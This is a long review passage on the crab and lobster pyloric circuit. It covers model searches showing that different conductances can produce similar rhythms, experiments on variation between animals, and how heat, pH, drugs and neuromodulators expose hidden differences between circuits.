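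Other patterns in the models also matched earlier experiments. The pyloric circuits tended to have a strong fast synapse and a weak slow one from the kernel to LP, a strong slow synapse from the kernel to PY, and a strong synapse from PY to LP. Nobody had built these patterns into the models, so they are some evidence that the models capture how the real circuit works. The firing order is weaker evidence, because Prinz and colleagues had already selected LP neurons that rebound sooner than PY neurons.

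### Limits of the search

Prinz and colleagues called their circuits "semi-realistic." They left out the VD and IC neurons and treated each remaining cell as a single compartment. Unlike real pyloric synapses, the model synapses did not weaken with use. The models also had no separate current for neuromodulators to activate.

The sampling was coarse, with no strengths between 30 and 100 nanosiemens and only 16 of the many possible neurons. The figure of 2.2% therefore applies only to circuits built from these neurons and strengths. A randomly assembled circuit would probably be much less likely to work, because all 16 neurons had already passed tests for suitable behavior.

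Some model pyloric circuits lacked one or more synapses, but Prinz and colleagues warned against concluding that those synapses are unnecessary. All their model neurons behaved regularly when isolated, but theoretical work had shown that if a neuron is chaotic on its own, the circuit can need an apparently spare synapse to keep the rhythm regular.

Prinz and colleagues also simulated each circuit in only one condition and from one starting state, so a circuit that can settle into either of two patterns would have shown only one. More importantly, circuits with matching rhythms in one condition may not match in another. *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes* describes parameter sets that give similar activity in one chemical environment but can respond in qualitatively different ways when that environment changes. Prinz and colleagues expected that fewer circuits would pass if each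 also had to respond properly to neuromodulators.

A different kind of model makes it less likely that the wide ranges are specific to these equations. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes pyloric circuits made of much simpler units, with no ion channels and only 15 parameters per circuit. Even among circuits selected for similar timing, seven of the 15 parameters covered more than 94% of the range the search allowed. The sample was too small to show how the parameters depended on one another.

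The 2004 search showed that model circuits with different parameters can produce the same rhythm. Prinz and colleagues predicted that real animals would also differ more in their conductances than in their rhythms, though Nowotny and colleagues later challenged the inference from models to animals.

### Changing channels and changing synapses

In 2025, Fournier and colleagues used 100 versions of their three-cell model to test how easily each working circuit breaks. They compared the effects of changing the intrinsic conductances (those of the neurons' own channels) with the effects of changing the synaptic ones.

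Each of the 34 conductances could take 1,000 values, which makes 10¹⁰² possible circuits, far too many to test, so Fournier and colleagues used a genetic algorithm. The algorithm scored 1,000 random circuits on how closely they matched a target rhythm of one cycle per second, then recombined and altered the circuits over 300 generations, favoring those with better scores. The team repeated this until they had 100 good models, whose conductances differed widely. The method finds working circuits in hours, but it does not show how common they are.

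They then disturbed each model in steps. At the 20% step, they multiplied each conductance by its own random number between 0.8 and 1.2. At the 100% step, the numbers ran from 0 to 2, so a conductance could fall to zero or double. At each step they made 1,000 random changes to the intrinsic conductances alone and another 1,000 to the synaptic conductances alone. This produced about two million simulations, too many to judge by eye, so they trained a classifier on 1,200 examples they had labeled with help from experimentalists. They kept only models on which the classifier was at least 95% accurate.

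All 100 models were more sensitive to changes in their intrinsic conductances than to changes in their synapses. Their sensitivity varied from model to model, even though their undisturbed rhythms were similar.

The intrinsic test changed 27 numbers at once and the synaptic test only seven, which probably accounts for part of the gap between their results. But Fournier and colleagues also took two of the models and varied only two conductances at a time, from zero to twice their starting values, and the gap remained for the pairs they tested. In the first model, 49% to 58% of the combinations of a cell's sodium and delayed-rectifier potassium conductances kept the rhythm pyloric, compared with 62%, 87% and 94% for three pairs of synapses. In the second model, the figures were 52% to 61% for the intrinsic pairs and 83% to 88% for the synaptic pairs. Other intrinsic pairs might matter less,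 because sodium and delayed-rectifier potassium are the two largest conductances in each cell.

In one of the disturbed circuits, the effect of a drop in sodium conductance depended on how the delayed-rectifier potassium conductance changed, and the ratio between the two mattered more than the size of either. Sodium conductance fell in both the LP and PY neurons. The LP neuron stopped spiking as its delayed-rectifier conductance rose, while the PY neuron kept spiking as its delayed-rectifier conductance fell even further than its sodium conductance.

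In this study, "robust" means only that the cells burst in the right order with at least two spikes per burst. In one example, changing the synapses slowed the rhythm and shifted its phases slightly, but the pattern remained similar. The study found that the order of firing usually survives changes in the synapses, but synapses may still have a considerable influence on timing.

The result may also depend on the kind of circuit. All seven synapses are inhibitory, and strengthening an inhibitory synapse adds less and less current as the cell's voltage nears the synapse's reversal potential. Strengthening an excitatory synapse can instead have a growing effect, because raising the voltage opens more of the cell's own channels. Fournier and colleagues accept that synapses could matter more in circuits dominated by excitation, but they expect their result to hold for other rhythmic circuits.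 The journal's editorial assessment, published with the paper, recommends testing the conclusion in other networks.

### Tight and loose combinations

Dividing conductances into intrinsic and synaptic still treats each one as a separate control. In the invented cell from earlier, the effect of changing one conductance depends on the other. Doubling one and halving the other leaves their product at 10, so the cell works as before. Doubling both raises the product to 40, and the cell fails. The conductances can therefore vary widely if one rises as the other falls, but only slightly if they rise together.

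Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, measured how tight or loose such combinations are in a three-cell pyloric model. They varied 20 parameters that set the numbers of the different ion channels in the cells, and they scored performance by how close the period or the duty cycles came to target values. Near the best setting, the score falls off as

F ≈ F_max − ½ (λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + … + λ₂₀d₂₀²)

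F is the score and F_max is its highest value. Each d is the distance moved along one combination of parameters, and each λ is the curvature of the score in that direction. The combinations are chosen so that their effects on the score add up. (The λs are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the score's second derivatives, and the combinations are its eigenvectors.) A combination is tight if its λ is large and loose if its λ is small. For the invented cell, take the logarithms of the two conductances as the parameters and half the squared error in the logarithm of the conductances' product as the penalty. The curvatures are then 2 for the tight combination and 0 for the loose one.

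In the pyloric model, the largest curvature was about 10¹⁰ times the smallest. Because the loss in the score grows with the square of the distance, the parameters can move about 100,000 times (√10¹⁰) as far along the loosest combination as along the tightest for the same loss. The other curvatures were spread almost evenly between these extremes on a logarithmic scale, with roughly two per factor of ten, so no obvious cutoff separated the combinations that matter from those that can be ignored.

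This analysis complements the 2004 search, which covered a wide range of parameter values but only at a few points. The curvatures describe the area immediately around one good setting in fine detail, but they do not show how far from it a loose direction stays loose. They also depend on the units chosen for the parameters and on the score. Bauer and colleagues scored only the period and duty cycles. Also scoring the phases or the response to a neuromodulator could put tighter limits on parameter combinations that now look loose.

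Animals in a population could differ greatly along the loose combinations while nearly all of them performed close to the best possible level. Bauer and colleagues argue that we should expect this unless something else restricts the parameters. Different conductances in different crabs would therefore not show that evolution or development had tuned the circuits badly.

### Many solutions, but not any values

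A part can be indispensable even if its parameter belongs to a loose combination. In the invented cell, the first conductance can be 0.1, 1 or 100 if the second compensates. But if the first is zero, the product is zero whatever the second is, and the cell cannot work. Bauer and colleagues make the same point about a gene network that controls the early development of the fruit fly. Its parameters have many loose combinations, yet deleting a gene lowers performance even if all the remaining parameters readjust.

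Even when each conductance can vary widely, very few combinations may work. Suppose a circuit has 34 conductances and works whenever each is in the correct half of its range. Each conductance would look loosely controlled, but only about one in 17 billion (2³⁴) circuits with randomly chosen values would work. Real requirements are more complicated because the values that work for one conductance depend on the others. In the search by Prinz and colleagues, nearly 98% of the circuits failed the strict test, although every neuron in them was suitable and almost every synaptic strength appeared in some circuit that passed.

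Even a precise measurement of one conductance may therefore not help much in predicting whether a circuit will work. An LP neuron with three times the usual A-current could be faulty, or its other currents could compensate. To tell which, a physiologist would need to measure those other currents in the same cell, and probably some of its synapses too. Such compensation also makes it difficult to infer conductances from a recording of the rhythm, because the recording may determine a combination of conductances precisely while leaving each one uncertain.

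## Whether real animals differ in their circuit parameters

The 2004 search used models, so it did not show that real crabs or lobsters differ in their conductances. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz and colleagues concluded only that animals "could" differ considerably. Development might still bring every animal close to the same values. Physiologists had to measure conductances in many individuals to find out, and Marder's and Selverston's laboratories came to nearly opposite conclusions.

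### Currents and messenger RNA

In 2006, David Schulz, Jean-Marc Goaillard and Marder tested the common assumption that neurons of the same type have the same intrinsic properties. They measured three potassium currents in crab LP neurons under voltage clamp and counted the messenger RNA (mRNA) for the matching channels. Cells build proteins from mRNA, so the count is a guide to how many channels of each type the cell is making. All three currents and their mRNAs varied two- to fourfold from crab to crab.

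Measurement error probably doesn't explain most of this variation. LP neurons with more mRNA for the A-current or the calcium-activated potassium current also had more of the current itself, and unrelated errors in two methods would not agree in this way. The two PD neurons of the same crab also had similar mRNA counts for the A-current and the h-current, although the counts differed between crabs. An error affecting everything taken from one crab could produce the same pattern, so the agreement between mRNA and current is the stronger evidence.

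In 2007 the same three researchers extended the counts to other cell types in the STG. The amount of mRNA for a given channel varied up to fivefold, but the amounts for certain pairs of channels rose and fell together, and these pairs differed between cell types.

In *Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons* (2009), Tobin, Cruz-Bermúdez and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the nine-neuron ganglion that drives the crab's heart. They counted the mRNA for eight channels in its five large motor neurons and found that the counts varied three- to ninefold. Of the 28 possible pairs of channels, 15 were correlated, all positively. An error that raised or lowered all of a cell's counts together, such as a poor yield, would create spurious positive correlations. The team therefore scaled each cell's counts to a reference RNA and accepted only pairs that correlated both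 with and without the scaling. The 13 uncorrelated pairs are further evidence against a large error of this kind, which would have made nearly all of them correlate.

Collection date was another source of variation in the heart data. Tobin and colleagues collected cells in August of one year and in October and November of the next, and the August cells had about five times as much mRNA for the h-current as the November cells. Pooling crabs from different seasons could therefore exaggerate how much they differ at any one time, but the mRNA counts also varied widely within each batch.

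### Sixty-nine crabs

In 2009 Goaillard, Adam Taylor, Schulz and Marder compared the variation in parameters with the rhythm. They recorded 137 pyloric cycles, or about two minutes, from each of 69 crabs. Across crabs, the average period ranged from 0.53 to 1.44 seconds, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 18.8%. Within each crab, the period varied by only 1.5% on average. The phases did not depend on the period and were similar from crab to crab.

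In 22 crabs, they also measured how strongly AB and PD inhibit LP. They held LP at a series of voltages while the rest of the circuit kept running and measured the synaptic current at each voltage. The slope of current against voltage gives the total synaptic conductance, G, and the voltage at which the current is zero is the combined reversal potential, E. AB's glutamate synapse reverses at about −70 millivolts and PD's acetylcholine synapse at about −90, so E shows how much each contributes:

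g_AB = G · (E + 90) / 20

g_PD = G · (−70 − E) / 20

G averaged 154 nanosiemens and E averaged −77.5 millivolts. These values give about 96 nanosiemens for AB and 58 for PD, close to the averages of 97 and 57 that Goaillard and colleagues obtained by fitting each crab's data. They also measured the modulator-activated inward current in 15 crabs by puffing the peptide CCAP onto LP.

| Quantity measured in LP | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Crabs |
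|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance of the synapse from AB | 97 nS | 32 nS | 32.5% | 22 |
| Conductance of the synapses from PD | 57 nS | 23 nS | 40.5% | 22 |
| Total of the two | 154 nS | 29 nS | 18.9% | 22 |
| Peak modulator-activated current | 3.19 nA | 1.23 nA | 38.6% | 15 |

Crabs with a strong synapse from AB tended to have weak ones from PD (r = −0.46). This trade-off made total inhibition vary less from crab to crab. Its standard deviation was 29 nanosiemens, but would have been about 39 if the two inputs had varied independently.

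The method could exaggerate this trade-off. At the average conductance, an error of 1 millivolt in E shifts 7.7 nanosiemens of estimated conductance from one synapse to the other, and an error of 3 millivolts would shift 23, which is as large as the standard deviation for PD. Goaillard and colleagues repeated the analysis with other assumed reversal potentials and obtained the same main results, but that check does not cover errors that differ from crab to crab. The sample also leaves the size of the correlation uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.74 to −0.05.

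LP's timing is better evidence that the differences are real. The stronger the synapses from PD, the later in the cycle LP began to fire (r = 0.77). The team had recorded this timing from the nerves before putting an electrode into any cell, so random errors in the synaptic measurements would have weakened the correlation rather than produced it. The direction of the correlation also makes sense, because PD's inhibition lasts longer than AB's.

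LP also fired later in crabs with more modulator-activated current (r = 0.75), even though the current excites LP and should make it fire sooner. Goaillard and colleagues suggested that the current partly compensates for strong inhibition from PD, and the two did rise together (r = 0.56). If so, among crabs with equally strong PD synapses, LP should fire earlier in those with more of the current. The three correlations together suggest the opposite, with a partial correlation of about +0.6 between current and phase when PD synapse strength is held constant. This estimate is rough because the correlations come from different numbers of crabs and noise in the synaptic measurements would push it upward. Still, some other factor may be both increasing the current and making LP fire later.

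The channel counts were also clear in some cases and uncertain in others. In 11 crabs, LP's mRNA levels for the h-current and the A-current correlated with its firing delay in seconds (0.77 and 0.68) but not significantly with its phase (0.32 and 0.23). This is weak evidence of a difference, because with 11 crabs a correlation of 0.32 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.77. In the PD neurons of eight crabs, mRNA levels for the A-current correlated strongly with the pyloric period (0.82 to 0.96, depending on which PD neuron the team used from crabs that had supplied both).

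### Removing a current to expose hidden differences

Szűcs and Selverston argued in *Consistent Dynamics Suggests Tight Regulation of Biophysical Parameters in a Small Network* (2006) that the pyloric neurons of different animals are much more alike than the 2004 models implied. They blocked one class of channels or synapses at a time in spiny lobsters and checked whether the animals began to differ, rather than measuring each conductance.

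Suppose a neuron takes 100 milliseconds to recover from inhibition, plus a delay caused by its A-current and minus an advance caused by its h-current. In one lobster, the delay and the advance are both 20 milliseconds, and in another they are both 80. Both neurons recover in 100 milliseconds. If an experimenter blocks the A-current, the first neuron recovers in 80 milliseconds and the second in 20, which reveals the difference. If the two lobsters had the same currents, their recovery times would still match after the block.

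Szűcs and Selverston blocked the A-current with 4-aminopyridine, the glutamate synapses with picrotoxin and the acetylcholine synapses with atropine. In 12 lobsters, 4-aminopyridine raised the burst frequency by 52.6 ± 10.8% (mean and standard deviation). PD neurons normally fire faster toward the end of a burst, but without the A-current they fired fastest near the beginning. The table gives some of the results, with standard deviations across animals. Its shape factor would be −1 for a burst that only speeds up and +1 for one that only slows down.

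| Drug | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-aminopyridine | Burst frequency (cycles per second) | 1.56 ± 0.13 | 2.37 ± 0.14 |
| 4-aminopyridine | Shape factor of the PD burst | −0.30 ± 0.06 | 0.28 ± 0.06 |
| Picrotoxin | Burst frequency (cycles per second) | 1.76 ± 0.24 | 1.80 ± 0.20 |
| Picrotoxin | LP-to-PD phase | 0.416 ± 0.072 | 0.308 ± 0.060 |
| Atropine | Burst frequency (cycles per second) | 1.65 ± 0.22 | 1.97 ± 0.26 |
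| Atropine | LP-to-PD phase | 0.450 ± 0.056 | 0.665 ± 0.144 |

Szűcs and Selverston tested 11 measures with each drug. The drugs often changed the averages a great deal but usually had little effect on the differences between animals, and none of the measures showed a statistically significant increase in variance. The researchers concluded that pyloric neurons have tightly regulated properties and that the circuit develops toward a target set of values.

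Szűcs and Selverston could not exclude the possibility that each circuit had quickly readjusted to the block, but they thought it unlikely. The neurons would have had to rebalance their remaining channels within minutes, and an animal never loses a whole class of channels in nature. Natural neuromodulators also support their case. A modulator can alter several currents at once, yet its effect is much the same in different animals, which would be surprising if each animal had a different balance of currents. Making and operating channels also takes energy, which might favor one efficient set of values.

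Some of the variation measured in other studies depends on what the neuron was doing beforehand. In the crab's IC neuron, for example, potassium currents varied two- to fivefold but also changed with the cell's earlier activity. Voltage clamp is also imprecise in cells with long branches, because the amplifier cannot hold the distant parts at the chosen voltage.

### What a consistent response excludes

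The burst frequencies are the best evidence for tight regulation. Blocking the A-current raised the average frequency by 0.81 cycles per second. If the current's size varied by 30% between lobsters, and its effect on frequency were proportional to its size and exactly compensated by other currents, the block would expose differences of about 0.24 cycles per second. The standard deviation across animals would then rise from 0.13 to about 0.28. It rose only to 0.14, so it is unlikely that these lobsters had compensated in this way for variation that large.

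The method is also reasonable in principle, since the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research's *Stability despite perturbation* (2020) describes computer models in which disturbances revealed differences between circuits that had seemed identical. But a consistent response across animals is mainly evidence against differences in conductances that compensate for one another, and conductances can also vary without compensation.

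In crabs, the mRNA counts suggest that animals with more A-current in their PD neurons have slower rhythms. Blocking the current would then remove a cause of the differences in speed and make the animals more alike. In the lobsters, though, this effect could hide only limited variation, because their frequencies had a standard deviation of only 0.13 cycles per second before the block. If we again assume proportional effects, a current that accounted for all of that spread would vary by only about 16%.

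A conductance can also vary without much effect on the output. The model circuits of Fournier and colleagues, for example, were fairly robust to changes in their synapses, so lobsters with different synapses might respond similarly to picrotoxin or atropine.

The statistical test is another weakness, because failing to detect an increase in variance doesn't show that there was none. With 12 preparations before and after a drug, even an ordinary comparison of variances detects an increase only if the standard deviation rises about 1.9-fold. Szűcs and Selverston used the Brown-Forsythe test, which is less affected by a single outlier but can miss real changes in small samples.

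In atropine, the standard deviation of the LP-to-PD phase rose from 0.056 to 0.144, and that of the rest of the cycle, from PD to LP, rose from 0.046 to 0.090, but neither increase was statistically significant. Atropine removes PD's share of the inhibition of LP and leaves AB's. If the two shares trade off in lobsters as they seem to in crabs, removing one should make LP's timing vary more between animals, as the measured values did here. Picrotoxin, which removes AB's share and leaves PD's, should also increase the spread, but it did not. Picrotoxin also blocks the synapses from PY to LP, which complicates the comparison, so these experiments do not settle whether lobster synapses compensate for one another.

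The standard deviation of one measure, the PD-to-LP phase, also rose from 0.028 to 0.093 in 4-aminopyridine, while that of the LP-to-PD phase hardly changed. Since the two phases together make up a cycle, a few unusual preparations are a likelier explanation than a general increase in variability.

### Isolated LP neurons

In 2007 Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, in *Models wagging the dog*, questioned whether a database of models can show how animals build their circuits. The objection is serious because such a search counts combinations that a modeler has chosen, and development may never produce most of them. However, Nowotny and colleagues concluded only that the question remained open, not that animals had been shown to share the same parameters. By then, the case for variation also rested on the 2006 measurements, which do not depend on the database.

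In *Probing the Dynamics of Identified Neurons with a Data-Driven Modeling Approach*, Nowotny, Levi and Selverston (2008) used photoinactivation and picrotoxin to isolate the LP neurons of six spiny lobsters from the rest of the circuit. The isolated neurons fired irregularly and differed more from one another than LP neurons do in the intact circuit. Their average interval between spikes ranged from 47 to 204 milliseconds.

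The neurons looked more alike when the experimenters injected steady currents from −4 to +2 nanoamperes. At the most negative currents, they fired short, regular bursts. As the current became more positive, the bursts lengthened and the silences between them shortened in all six neurons. The bursts also became irregular, and eventually the neurons fired continuously. Burst frequency changed less consistently, rising clearly in three neurons, falling in one and showing no significant trend in two.

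These results partly support both views. The six neurons responded similarly to input, as one would expect if evolution had shaped them to work in a circuit, but their activity at any given current differed considerably. Some of that difference may come from damage by the electrode, which makes a small hole through which current leaks. One neuron with no injected current often resembled another at −0.5 nanoamperes. The same problem had once led leech researchers to think that certain heart interneurons could not burst in isolation, until recordings made without piercing the membrane showed that they could.

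Nowotny and colleagues then built a model of one of the six neurons and changed its parameters one at a time. The tolerance depended on what counted as the same behavior:

- If the model had to reproduce its original firing closely with no injected current, one potassium conductance could fall by only 0.1% or rise by 0.8%. The slow calcium conductance could change tenfold in either direction.
- If the model only had to keep the same trends in response to injected current, the tightest limit was about 17%, and many conductances could rise or fall tenfold.

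In another test, the critics of the 2004 search changed the conductance for one calcium current by 30% in their model of a single neuron and let a fitting program readjust it together with two potassium conductances. The program found different combinations that performed about as well as the original, so their own model had many acceptable solutions. Because they started from one set of fitted values, the test gives little evidence of how much real lobsters differ.

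### How large the measured differences are

Part of the disagreement comes from how the two laboratories describe variation. Szűcs and Selverston cited voltage-clamp studies of several pyloric neurons in which standard deviations were below 30% of the mean, and considered this variation small. Schulz, Goaillard and Marder emphasized two- to fourfold ranges. These descriptions can fit the same data. In a sample of 15 neurons from a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 30% of the mean, the largest value is typically about three times the smallest. The range also tends to widen as researchers add animals, even if the underlying variation stays the same.

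Researchers disagree more clearly about the most extreme models, in which a sodium conductance can differ eightfold or a synapse can be either absent or strong. Szűcs and Selverston accepted that real neurons might vary three- to fourfold, but pointed out that no measurement came close to the differences in the models. The 2009 crab data narrowed this gap by showing an almost sixfold range in the modulator-activated current, but they don't show that real animals can have all the values that work in a model.

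The two laboratories also studied different species. Most of the direct evidence for variation comes from wild-caught Jonah crabs, while the drug experiments used spiny lobsters. In the lobster, stronger inhibition from PD goes with earlier firing in LP, the opposite of what Goaillard and colleagues found in the crab. This may reflect a difference between the species or between the experimental methods. The findings of variable conductances in crabs and consistent drug responses in lobsters can therefore both be correct. A direct comparison would require measuring the currents and testing the drugs in the same species, preferably in the same animals.

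### When variation affects the output

The 2009 correlations suggest that not all the variation between crabs is evidence of degeneracy. LP neurons fired later in crabs with stronger PD synapses, so these crabs did not have the same output as the others. The correlation was 0.77, so differences in the PD synapses can statistically account for about 59% of the variation in LP's phase.

These crabs all produced bursts in the usual order, so a normal rhythm is possible with different synapses. But the synapses were not interchangeable in their effect on the exact phase of LP, or at least the rest of the circuit had not fully compensated for their differences. Similarly, if more A-current in PD neurons slows the rhythm, variation in that current contributes to the differences in period between crabs and is poor evidence that different currents can produce the same period.

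A lack of correlation between a conductance and the output is also ambiguous. The A-current would not correlate with the rhythm if it had no effect on the rhythm, or if another current compensated perfectly for changes in the A-current. Recordings from undisturbed animals cannot distinguish these cases, so the drug experiments of Szűcs and Selverston are valuable even if their conclusion went too far.

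Correlations between conductances are better evidence of compensation, but they can be a by-product of how cells make channels. Taylor, Goaillard and Marder built about 1,300 model LP neurons that behaved like the real cell, and the models did not show the strong correlations found in crabs. A neuron can apparently function without these correlations, though they may still be useful. According to *Neuromodulators, not activity, control coordinated expression of ionic currents* (2007), modulatory input controls how several currents vary together over the long term, so the state of the preparation can also affect the correlations researchers find.

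Individual crabs almost certainly differ in their currents and in some of their synapses by more than measurement error can explain. The evidence that these differences compensate for one another is weaker.

### Measurements that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would measure many currents and synapses in each animal, record the animal's rhythm, and then use a drug to block a current such as the A-current. Researchers would need to repeat some measurements in each animal to estimate the measurement error. Before applying the drug, they could put the animal's own values into a conductance-based model and predict its response.

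If these individual models predicted the responses better than one model built from average values, the measured differences would matter. To test for compensation, researchers could swap one current's values among the models and leave everything else unchanged. If each animal's own set of values produced a normal rhythm but the mixed sets often failed, the currents in each animal would have to be matched to one another. If the mixed sets worked just as well, the variation would be harmless or mostly error.

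Current methods make it difficult to measure all these values in one animal. To isolate the modulator-activated current, Goaillard and colleagues had to block spikes, glutamate synapses and some potassium channels, which stops the circuit from working normally. Counting mRNA requires removing the neuron. Tobin and colleagues could measure at most six channel genes per cell, so they needed three groups of cells to compare every pair among eight genes.

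Measuring every conductance in each crab would be a bigger obstacle than getting enough crabs. A circuit with 34 maximal conductances, like the model of Fournier and colleagues, has 561 possible pairs of conductances. About 80 crabs would give an 80% chance of detecting any particular correlation of 0.5, even with a strict correction for testing so many pairs.

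## What heat, hormones and other perturbations reveal about circuits that look alike

Circuits that produce the same rhythm in one condition may behave differently in another, so Szűcs and Selverston looked for hidden differences by blocking one class of channels at a time. Heat is a broader disturbance because it speeds up every channel and synapse, each to a different degree.

Physiologists express this sensitivity as a Q10, the factor by which a rate rises when the temperature rises by 10 °C. Suppose that in two hypothetical circuits, LP starts to fire 400 milliseconds into a 1,000-millisecond cycle, a phase of 0.40. In both, the delay consists of two successive processes, one with a Q10 of 2 and one with a Q10 of 4. These take 300 and 100 milliseconds in the first circuit, and 100 and 300 in the second. Warming by 10 °C shortens the delay to 150 + 25 = 175 milliseconds in the first and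 50 + 75 = 125 in the second. If both cycles shorten to 435 milliseconds, LP's phase stays at 0.40 in the first circuit but falls to 0.29 in the second, a difference between the circuits that could not be detected from LP's timing at the original temperature.

### Heating the pyloric circuit

In 2010 Lamont Tang, Marder and colleagues warmed Jonah crab ganglia from 7 to 23 °C. The pyloric rhythm sped up about fourfold, with a Q10 of about 2.3, but the phases of PD, LP and PY hardly changed. The currents and synapses that help set LP's phase had Q10s between 1.8 and 4. Over 16 degrees, a Q10 of 1.8 gives a 2.6-fold increase and a Q10 of 4 gives a ninefold one, so parts of the circuit changed by very different amounts while the phases stayed nearly constant.

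The crabs could still have had different conductances. If both processes in the invented circuits had a Q10 of 2.3, the delay would shrink to 174 milliseconds in each circuit, and heating them would not reveal their differences. Tang and colleagues also simulated more than 1,000 model neurons with different maximal conductances, and found that LP kept its phase more easily when the Q10s of its currents were close to 2. They suggested that evolution may restrict the Q10s even where it allows the conductances to vary.

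In 2012 Tang, Marder and colleagues heated the ganglion above 23 °C. The rhythm became irregular and eventually broke down, which they called a "crash", but it recovered when they cooled the ganglion. The phases also differed more from crab to crab at these temperatures than at moderate ones. Some of this variation came from the temperature of the water the crabs had been kept in. Above 23 °C, ganglia from animals kept in cold water for at least three weeks had less regular rhythms than those from animals kept in warm water, although the two groups had been indistinguishable between 11 and 23 °C.

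Neuromodulators also affect how well the ganglion's rhythms tolerate heat. Sara Haddad and Marder reported in 2018 that the rhythm tolerated heat less well after they removed its modulatory input. Proctolin and the muscarinic drug oxotremorine made the rhythm more robust, while serotonin made it less so. *Neuromodulation Enables Temperature Robustness and Coupling Between Fast and Slow Oscillator Circuits* describes the gastric mill rhythm as robust to temperature only when modulatory input compensates for the change.

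Crabs also varied considerably in how well their rhythms withstood heat, which Haddad and Marder took as a sign of hidden differences in many cell and circuit parameters. They are probably right, but nobody measured conductances in the same crabs, so we can't tell from the crashes which parameters were responsible. Two ganglia with identical channels could fail at different temperatures if one received more proctolin or if the dissection damaged one.

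An experiment on the sea slug *Tritonia* came closer to identifying a cause. In *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility*, Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz found differences in the swimming circuit that had no effect on normal swimming but predicted how badly a particular brain lesion would impair it. The impairment correlated with where one neuron started its spikes, which depended on the strength of a synapse onto that neuron. The impairment also changed when the researchers artificially changed the synapse's strength, a kind of test that the heat experiments did not include.

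### Acid and base

*Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly* reports a similar experiment with acidity. The pyloric rhythm generally continued between pH 6.1 and 8.8, a 500-fold range in hydrogen ion concentration, and failed in some preparations outside that range. The ganglion that drives the crab's heart was also robust, but it was more sensitive to base and the STG to acid, so how well a circuit tolerates one extreme is a poor guide to how well it tolerates the other.

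In the same experiment, a previously absent gastric-like rhythm appeared in 10 of 15 preparations at pH 8.8 or above and in 4 of 15 at pH 6.1 or below. It also appeared in 5 of the 15 as they recovered from extreme acid and in 7 as they recovered from extreme base. Preparations that produced the rhythm in one of these conditions tended to produce it in the others, which suggests a lasting difference between preparations rather than chance. The difference could lie in the gastric mill neurons or in the projection neurons that activate them.

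### The same rhythm from different currents

Leandro Alonso and Marder studied how a circuit can keep its rhythm while its parts change by different amounts. In 2020 they described pyloric models with different conductances, each of which kept the normal firing order over a range of temperatures. Within a single model, each current's relative contribution shifted gradually as the temperature rose. Deleting a current could therefore have qualitatively different effects at low and high temperatures. A circuit that looks unchanged at two temperatures may be producing its rhythm somewhat differently at each.

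Schapiro, Rittenberg and colleagues, in *Ih block reveals separation of timescales in pyloric rhythm response*, found something comparable in living ganglia when they blocked the h-current with cesium and warmed the preparations from 11 to 21 °C. The block made LP fire earlier in the cycle at 11 °C, and earlier still as the temperature rose. It also reduced how much the rhythm sped up with warming. Normally the rhythm speeds up steadily as the temperature rises, but without the h-current it first slowed down and sped up only once the temperature had settled. An experiment at 11 °C alone would have missed much of what the current does.

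### Hidden differences in 7,690 model circuits

Researchers can compare a model circuit's response directly with its conductances. Onasch and Gjorgjieva did this for half-center oscillators in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* (2020), the study that the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research summarized. They generated 750 model neurons with random conductances for seven channel types and connected them in pairs by mutual inhibition. About half of the 281,625 possible pairs could alternate properly with suitable synapses. Onasch and Gjorgjieva kept 7,690 circuits in which the two cells fired half a cycle apart, to within 3% of the cycle.

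They then raised or lowered one conductance at a time in 15 steps. At each step *i* they calculated a number s_i for how close the phase difference stayed to its original value, and the average gave the circuit's stability to that perturbation:

θ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₅) / 15

Circuits with nearly the same starting pattern had very different stabilities. For each perturbation, Onasch and Gjorgjieva took the most and least stable fifths of the circuits and trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their conductances. Certain combinations of conductances predicted a circuit's response even when the other conductances were unknown. They also fitted a formula, (αθ₁ + βθ₂)^γ, to estimate a circuit's stability when two conductances change together from its stabilities when each changes alone, θ₁ and θ₂. Such a formula could help predict the effects of neuromodulators.

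The circuits were alike only in that they alternated, and their periods could range from 100 to 800 milliseconds. The stability score also doesn't measure speed, so a circuit that slowed to half its frequency but kept alternating evenly would score perfectly. Using a second output measure might have changed how the circuits were grouped.

### Can a modulator work reliably on different circuits?

If crabs with similar rhythms have different conductances, a neuromodulator might speed up the rhythm in one animal and slow it in another. In 2009 Rachel Grashow, Ted Brookings and Marder tested this with hybrid circuits, part living and part artificial. They used dynamic clamp to add mutual inhibition and an artificial h-current to two crab GM neurons, which do not normally form a half-center oscillator. They varied the strengths of the synapses and the h-current to map which combinations made the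 two cells burst in turn, then repeated the mapping with serotonin or oxotremorine applied.

Both substances increased the number of combinations that produced alternating bursts, and on average both made the bursts more frequent. Some combinations slowed down, however, so the average response, though reliable, did not predict what would happen in every circuit. Grashow and colleagues compared these exceptions to drugs that work in most patients and have the opposite effect in a few. Their method is strong on this point because they set the conductances themselves, but they varied only two, and the GM neurons also had their own unmeasured currents.

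Hybrid circuits of the same kind later showed how such exceptions can arise. Morozova and colleagues (2022) compared two ways in which a pair of mutually inhibiting neurons can take turns firing. In a "release" circuit, the active neuron stops firing, which frees its partner from inhibition. In an "escape" circuit, the silent neuron overcomes the inhibition and shuts its partner down. They could favor either mechanism by choosing the voltage at which the artificial synapses began to act.

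Release circuits worked across a wide range of synaptic and h-current conductances but failed easily when warmed, whereas escape circuits needed closely matched conductances but tolerated warming. Adding the modulator-activated inward current restored the rhythm in release circuits and had little effect in escape circuits. Morozova and colleagues point out that normal activity may not show which mechanism a circuit uses, even though the mechanism determines how the circuit will respond to a perturbation.

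Modulators also appear to reduce differences between animals. *Neuromodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Neuronal Output* reports that excitatory modulation made the responses of an isolated, identified neuron more similar across crabs. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* reports a similar effect in whole circuits exposed to several modulators at low concentrations. A living ganglion normally receives many modulators at once, so tests with one drug at a high dose may exaggerate the differences between animals.

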